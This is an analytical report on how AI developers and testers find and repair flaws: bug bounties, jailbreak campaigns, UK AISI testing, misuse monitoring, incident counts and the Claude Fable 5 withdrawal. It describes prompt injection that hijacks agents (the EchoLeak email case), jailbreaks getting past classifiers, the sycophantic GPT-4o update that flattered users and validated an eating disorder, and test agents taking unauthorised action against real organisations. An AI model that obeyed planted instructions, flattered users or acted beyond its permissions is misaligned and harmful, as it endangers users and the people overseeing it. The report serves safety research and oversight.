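A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A researcher sends the company a description of the flaw and evidence that it exists. The company tries to reproduce the flaw, and pays more for more serious ones. The bounty's scope rules define which flaws qualify.

OpenAI's first bug bounty programme, which began in April 2023, covered ordinary security flaws but not the models' behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

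On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a Safety Bug Bounty for some of the problems it had excluded. The programme covers planted text that hijacks an agent, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls. A hijack by planted text qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. Flaws outside these categories may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix them through discrete steps.

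General jailbreaks don't qualify, but OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, for which researchers have to apply. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), researchers had to find one jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A team that needed several jailbreaks to get all ten answers could win a smaller prize. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026), a campaign for GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, with five questions.

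Anthropic has also paid for universal jailbreaks in a narrow field, offering up to $15,000 in the trial of its prototype classifiers. The two companies' programs differ mainly in timing, since Anthropic's testers attacked a filter that was too strict to release, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack a model that the public was already using. Developers have time to redesign a prototype after testing it, but testing the released product shows them whether the safeguards that people rely on are effective.

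| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, from November 2026 | Flaws in OpenAI's software | $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacks and other listed safety flaws | $7,500 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 biology campaign | One jailbreak for all ten questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic prototype trial | A universal jailbreak | $15,000 |

The $7,500 figure comes from the journalist Tom Quinn, and the $172,000 figure from Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Only exceptional findings can earn that much. An ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT earns at most $30,000 before bonuses. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* describes an earlier increase in the top reward, from $20,000 to $100,000. Both increases apply to the security programme, so a researcher who can find either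 kind of flaw has much more reason to look for faults in ordinary software.

### What the scope rules suggest about repairs

The 50% rule makes reports easier to check. If a hijack works half the time, ten attempts will almost certainly reproduce it, and ten failures in a row after a repair are good evidence that the repair helped. If the hijack works 1% of the time, OpenAI would need about 300 failures in a row, by the 3/*n* rule, to conclude that the repair helped.

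But the rule excludes flaws that could affect many people. Planted text that works 5% of the time and reaches a million agents would hijack 50,000 of them. Many prize-winning attacks might not qualify either. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% threshold far too high. It counts only six rewards in the programme's history and gives the average recent payment as $250, the minimum. The post's most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but few researchers may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be trying to pay for as little as possible. The post dates the programme to July 2025, months before the public launch, so its count may include a period when few people could take part.

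The rules are consistent with OpenAI expecting to be able to fix hijacked agents but not jailbreaks in general. Even if the model still obeys planted instructions, OpenAI can stop the agent from sending data to a stranger or make it ask the user first. When a jailbreak produces forbidden text, there is no such action to block, so OpenAI has to retrain the model or improve a filter, and neither will stop every rewording of the jailbreak.

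A company might also exclude jailbreaks because of the cost, even if it could fix each one. Paying even $250 for each of the 62,000 successes in the 2025 contest would have cost $15.5 million, and many of them were probably variations on a few attacks. The GPT-5 campaign limited the cost by reserving its main prizes for the first to succeed. The largest prize was for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, the kind that would do the most damage.

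### Two reported flaws

On 25 July 2026, the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's internal systems. Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, explain that the attack combined an outdated image-processing library in OpenAI's help forum with a fault in the company's sign-in system. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in to the forum. To prove it, the team used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's private code, then stopped testing.

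The team had already sent its first report through OpenAI's bug bounty, and OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later. OpenAI paid the team $6,500 on 1 September. It later raised its rewards and offered a top-up on bounties from the 30 days before the increase, but the team's award was too early to qualify. The team's timeline lists no abuse by anyone else, but only OpenAI and the forum's host, Discourse, have the records that could rule it out.

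The team used Claude to look for flaws in the image-processing library, but no part of the attack required a model to misbehave. The library's maintainers had changed the vulnerable code the year before, but the forum's copy didn't include the change. People who download AI models can miss fixes in the same way.

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, which might read them while answering an unrelated question and follow them, leaking company data. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and said that it had affected no customers.

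OpenAI could fix the sign-in fault and check that the same steps no longer worked. Microsoft could block the route by which the data escaped, but a model that reads outsiders' emails may still follow other planted instructions. This may be one reason Microsoft's fix took much longer, but the products and companies are too different for two cases to show that it was.

### How long government experts need to find a jailbreak

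UK AISI has tested leading AI systems since November 2023, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested, so they also measure how long an expert needs to find one.

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as long to bypass the newer system's safeguards against biological misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a large improvement, but the comparison covers only two systems, which UK AISI doesn't name, and one kind of misuse.

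In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that the time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the kind of request. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A bank worried about fraud would therefore learn little from the five-hour figure.

Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that UK AISI explains differences between companies the same way and reports less progress in protecting models with published weights. The explanation fits the contest results, in which the developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than a model's general ability.

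A later test shows that a repair can be hard to confirm. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier biology results because the requests and safeguards were different.

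Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate more of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A person with much less skill could use such a tool, so the hours an expert needs without it may overstate the protection.

Independent testers can cause accidents too. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its test environment. Dangerous tests therefore still need containment when an outside institute runs them, just as they do at OpenAI and Anthropic, where containment failed.

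### Sharing reports and protecting testers

If an attack works on several companies' models, reporting it to one of them leaves the others exposed. Security researchers usually tell a software vendor about a flaw privately and publish it once a fix is ready. Discourse, for example, had a fix within two days of Hacktron's report and published instructions the next day for everyone who ran its software. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a post on how far this approach could work for AI safeguards.

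The main difficulty is that a jailbreak may never have a complete fix. Publishing it could help attackers as long as the affected models remain in use, while keeping it secret prevents other developers from testing for it. Gray Swan's second contest used a compromise in which each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights, while the British and American institutes received all of them. The public received 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which had worked on any model with private weights.

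Under this arrangement, a developer still doesn't see the attacks that beat its rivals' private models, and those may be the attacks it most needs to see. Sharing every attack would help the developers of weaker models most. The developer of the strongest model would gain little and would risk a leak of the attacks that work best against its model, so it has a reason to refuse even if sharing would make customers as a whole safer.

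Testers also need to know that a company won't sue them or close their accounts for reporting a flaw. Scope rules can leave this unclear. OpenAI paid Hacktron for finding the fault in its sign-in system, but pointed out that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which the team needed to access to show how serious the fault was. A promise not to take action against good-faith testers would make such reports less risky, especially for flaws that no bounty covers.

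Developers have reasons to keep that promise narrow. A tester who breaks into a live system may see customers' private data or damage the service, and a criminal who is caught early could claim to be a researcher. Clear conditions would reduce these risks. For example, developers could require testers to stop as soon as they have proved a flaw, leave private data alone and report the flaw immediately. But OpenAI can't give anyone permission to break into a server that belongs to Discourse. For flaws that cross from one company's systems into another's, both companies would have to accept the same rules.

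## Observation of systems in use: monitoring, usage measures and incident records

Contests, bounties and expert tests mostly find flaws that people were looking for. Once a model is in use, its developer can also watch for failures in ordinary conversations. This monitoring tracks the model's actual behavior, unlike OpenAI's forecasts, which use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave.

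### What a developer can see

A developer that hosts its model can run automated checks on the traffic. Safety classifiers can flag dangerous requests as they arrive, and slower checks can review a sample of past conversations for deception or flattery. These checks cover far more conversations than people could read, but they detect only the problems their designers anticipated.

Users report other problems through complaints, thumbs-down ratings and posts on social media. These reports can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated, but users who enjoy a chatbot's flattery have no reason to report it. Investigators can look at everything an account has done. Fifty questions about one company's employees may each seem harmless but together suggest that someone is preparing a fraud.

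Developers can also study how people use their models without reading individual conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details, and a program groups similar descriptions. Staff see only groups large enough that no individual stands out. A bank could use this method to learn that many customers ask its chatbot about debt. But the minimum group size also hides rare events, so staff might never see three conversations about a new kind of fraud.

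### How Anthropic investigates misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the work of the team that investigates misuse of Claude. The team learns of suspicious activity from automated tools, the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules, outside intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review the activity to work out what the person was doing and how, and try to identify who was responsible where the evidence allows. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and shares them with governments, partners and the public when it considers this relevant. Google also uses classifiers, protections within the model and account bans against misuse of Gemini.

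Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Investigators linked it to the Russian state because one person involved spoke Russian and chose methods and targets typical of Russian state spies. Their conclusion also matched public reporting about a known group. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a confession or a payment record, which a developer will rarely have.

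The findings can also improve detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It then updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and extended its probes to cover warning signs found in the study.

### What the investigators miss

A banned user can come back with a new account or use somebody else's. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic may at first look like a legitimate customer's.

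Attackers also divide their work between different companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), which summarises research by Google, describes a China-linked espionage group that could send its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Each developer may then see only a harmless-looking part of the operation.

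A developer sees nothing when people run downloaded weights on their own machines. Encrypting messages on their way to a hosted model limits monitoring less, because the developer's servers have to decrypt a message before the model can process it. But if the developer keeps no readable copy, automated checks can act only during the conversation, and investigators can't review it later.

Keeping and reading more conversations would catch more misuse, but would expose more innocent people's private lives to the company's staff. It would also take a lot of work, because someone has to review whatever the checks flag.

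The 832 accounts in the study are therefore only the ones Anthropic caught. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The share among all attackers could be lower, since malware is probably easier to recognise than a polite email meant to deceive someone.

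A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose automated tools find 100 misused accounts and investigators, working separately, find 80, with 40 accounts on both lists. The tools caught half of the accounts that the investigators found. If the tools also caught half of all misused accounts, there are about 200 in total, and 60 escaped both methods. The true number is higher if the same careful attackers tend to evade both.

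### OpenAI's figures on suicide and psychosis

Monitoring can also measure how often people talk to a model when they are in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation. The company first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind and to good and bad responses, and mental health experts reviewed its definitions. It then used the guides to measure real traffic and retrain the model. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed the model's answers or rated them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company released the retrained model on 3 October 2025, a little over three weeks before it published its results.

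| Possible signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People implied | Share of messages | Reported fall in poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | About 80% |

The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, a total that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They can't be added because some people showed more than one kind of sign. The suicide figure for messages covers a wider range of signs, including implicit ones, than the figure for users.

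OpenAI's measure behind the 560,000 figure was possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the person had asked for. Windows Central goes further by describing these people as users turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. At the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in December 2026, the same rates would imply 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, but the rates may well have changed as more people joined.

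The falls in the last column come from comparing real traffic before and after the changes. OpenAI also had clinicians review more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, and they found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, an older model. In automated tests, the share of good responses rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and similar problems, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary conversations about them go badly.

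The new model did better on all three kinds of evidence, so some improvement is likely. How much harm the change prevented is much less clear, because OpenAI does not say how common poor responses were in real use before it. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people had received a poor response each week, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 people a week still receiving one. If the starting rate had been one in a hundred, it would leave 4,200. The fall in poor responses on suicide and self-harm also followed several changes at once, including other new safeguards, so retraining may not account for all of it.

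### What a company can't establish by measuring itself

OpenAI compares its measurements to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.10% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. About 640,000 would be real cases and 560,000 false alarms, and the detector would miss another 160,000 real cases. OpenAI doesn't publish the error rates that an outsider would need to correct its estimate.

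A small change in the detector could therefore look like a change in the users. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

The company also decided what counts as a good response, and its critics might use a different standard. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An independent group could check the work by grading a random sample of conversations, including some the detector had not flagged, but it would need access to extremely private material.

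Even perfect grading would measure only the responses, not whether a person called a crisis line or felt better the next day. The rates don't show that ChatGPT causes distress either, since people with suicidal thoughts also use search engines and telephones. Researchers could learn more by giving some consenting participants the old version and others the new, then following both groups, but it would be hard to justify knowingly giving people in danger the worse version.

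### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was much more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

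OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, the training program scores them using a mixture of reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

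This could happen as in the following invented example. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. The behaviour can change without anyone intending it, even when each signal is useful by itself.

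The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, including those of behaviour. The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It chose to follow the users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

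Testing the update on more users would probably not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the training and also used them to judge the trial. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval. The testers' vague discomfort was more useful because it didn't depend on whether people enjoyed the conversation.

The problem became obvious after the update was released to the public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints that the model had become obsequious. It also describes a test from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

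OpenAI spent the weekend watching early use and reading feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix for the worst of the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours and removed the new behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so the fault could affect a very large number of conversations in only a few days.

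OpenAI then promised to change how it releases models:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the numbers look good and the only evidence against it is testers' judgment.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

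This account and these promises come from OpenAI itself, which called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The episode is still strong evidence that use can reveal a fault that tests missed, because OpenAI had a clear interest in finding the fault before its customers did. But this fault was common and easy to notice. If a model gave dangerous encouragement to one person in a million, the company would receive few complaints and might take months to connect them.

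### What developers report about misuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people who misuse their models. Many of OpenAI's cases are covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one from Russia and one from Iran. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists.

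OpenAI gave the Russian campaign the second-highest impact rating on a scale that researchers use for influence operations, higher than it had rated any campaign before. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the operation. But the writers wanted to impress their bosses, and some even asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims.

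Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered romance scams and influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China.

Anthropic's September report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In the report, Anthropic also accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

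In September 2026, Help Net Security relayed Google's statement that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Google's next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, it describes a system that looked for and exploited software flaws with no human involved, and Google linked that system to activity against French websites. Attackers may have advanced in those two months, or Google may have found something that already existed. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

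These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen but poor evidence of how often, because the developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

### How a case enters an incident database

Public databases collect cases from many companies. The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that records both incidents, where an AI system has contributed to harm, and hazards, where it could.

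On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. The OECD's monitor then added an entry, *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026), with an AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the case qualified.

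The entry exists because OpenAI caught the campaign and announced it. If the company had missed the accounts or banned them without saying so, the database might have contained one fewer case, but the world would have been no safer. A developer can therefore make its record look worse by improving its monitoring and publishing more of what it finds.

The total also depends on what counts as one case in the database. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts could be recorded as 832 incidents, a smaller number of criminal operations, or a single news story.

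### Why a rising count doesn't show a rising rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly the amount of use, times the rate of harmful incidents, times the share of those incidents that somebody notices, publishes and records. A change in any of the three changes the count.

Suppose a database records 200 incidents in one year and 300 in the next. The table shows four ways this could happen. The user numbers match ChatGPT's growth between October 2025 and December 2026, and the other figures are invented.

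| | Users | Incidents per million users | Actual incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 800 million | 1 | 800 | 25% | 200 |
| Next year, if only use grows | 1.2 billion | 1 | 1,200 | 25% | 300 |
| Next year, if only reporting improves | 800 million | 1 | 800 | 37.5% | 300 |
| Next year, if the system becomes more dangerous | 800 million | 1.5 | 1,200 | 25% | 300 |
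| Next year, if the system becomes safer but use and reporting grow | 1.2 billion | 0.5 | 600 | 50% | 300 |

In the last row, the number of incidents has risen by half even though the risk to each user has halved. The total harm still matters, and when use grows but nothing else changes, there are 400 more incidents than the year before. But a developer needs the incident rate to know whether its safeguards are working.

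A count of zero has the same weakness. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers, apart from one case of illicit distillation. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks may explain much of this. But a fair comparison with Anthropic's other models would require knowing how much people used each model and how much misuse went unnoticed.

The right denominator for an incident rate depends on the harm. For flattery, it could be the number of conversations in which someone asks for advice. For prompt injection, it could be the number of times an agent reads material from a stranger. For an agent that makes payments, it could be the number of payments. Dividing by ChatGPT's total users would make a dangerous new payment feature look safe if hardly anyone had tried it yet.

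A database that includes chatbots, driverless cars and face recognition has no single sensible denominator for calculating an incident rate. Its entries are more useful as examples of what can go wrong, which developers can turn into tests.

To measure a trend, a developer can take random samples of conversations from two periods and grade them all with the same detector and definitions. The samples provide the number of failures and the amount of use, and using one detector keeps a change in method from looking like a change in risk. For harms too rare to appear in a sample, researchers have to rely on reported incidents. Laws that require serious incidents to be reported could make those counts more complete, but researchers still couldn't calculate a rate unless developers published how much people use each system.

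## Case report: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Much of how Anthropic got from a reported flaw to a repair in Claude Fable 5 is public, so this case shows steps that incident counts leave out. The US government forced the model off the market three days after its release because of a flaw that Amazon researchers had found.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies that defend important software, because criminals could do serious damage with its skill at attacking software. In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to these vetted partners without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. It offered Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights, to the public with extra safeguards.

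| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon tells US officials about a way around Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | The government puts both models under export controls, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
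| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

### The safeguards at launch

Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also lists a safeguard against work on building frontier AI models. By 11 June Anthropic had changed this safeguard so that it too passed requests to an Opus model.

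Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A bank's programmer who asked Fable to look for weaknesses in the bank's own payment software might therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. This annoys users, but an attacker who gets slightly past a classifier may reach only harmless material, and would have to get much further to obtain a working attack on someone else's servers.

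Anthropic also started keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic's staff can search this traffic for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. The company promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it felt more confident in its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. An outside bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 of those hours. In another test,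 an outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests.

UK AISI came closest to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from the system card that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic evidently didn't count this as universal, but the result suggests that thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak were weaker evidence of what a skilled team could do than the total implies.

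### What Amazon reported

Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its classifiers should have passed to Opus 4.8. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws.

Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the finding down, published the fullest description of the report. On 12 June the company mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

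Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had a lot to lose from a shutdown. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* relays reports that Amazon took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon may not have contacted officials entirely on its own initiative. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, though this remains unclear. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

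### The order of 12 June

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected. On the morning of Friday 12 June, officials tried for hours without success to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat.

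The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. US citizens could legally have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models remained available.

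CNAS describes this as the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check the nationality of people who use their AI.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government published very little of its case, and its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* summarises the administration's version, which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration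 then issued the order reluctantly.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Sacks's account and the Anthropic source's complaint about missing details could both be true. Officials may have demanded a withdrawal without telling the company enough to fix the problem.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief relayed the report. That would explain the hurry, but the sources gave no clear basis for the suspicion.

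Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration as Fable.

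Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day, and that the model is meant to answer them. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but admitted it knew very little about the specifics.

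Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. Nearly any model can find an easy vulnerability, so a test on easy ones can't show how the technique would perform on code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. That would require trying it on harder code and comparing the results with the unguarded model's. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's view would be stronger evidence if it had come from CAISI directly.

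The officials also had a reasonable argument for caution. One told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they fell below the level set by Mythos. On this view, a small flaw in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model's, because it could expose greater capabilities. A short pause to check how serious the flaw was might have been sensible, even if it later proved minor. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a product, since every developer's models have them, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

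### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that anything it misses isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a reworded version.

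The repair seems to have barely changed access to the answers that prompted it. Fable now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could already find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier is useful mainly if the technique would otherwise have worked on harder problems, which Anthropic denied.

It also had a drawback. Anthropic said it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say by how much. If it wrongly flagged one extra request in 200, a programmer who sends 100 requests a day would get one more answer from the older model every two days, on average.

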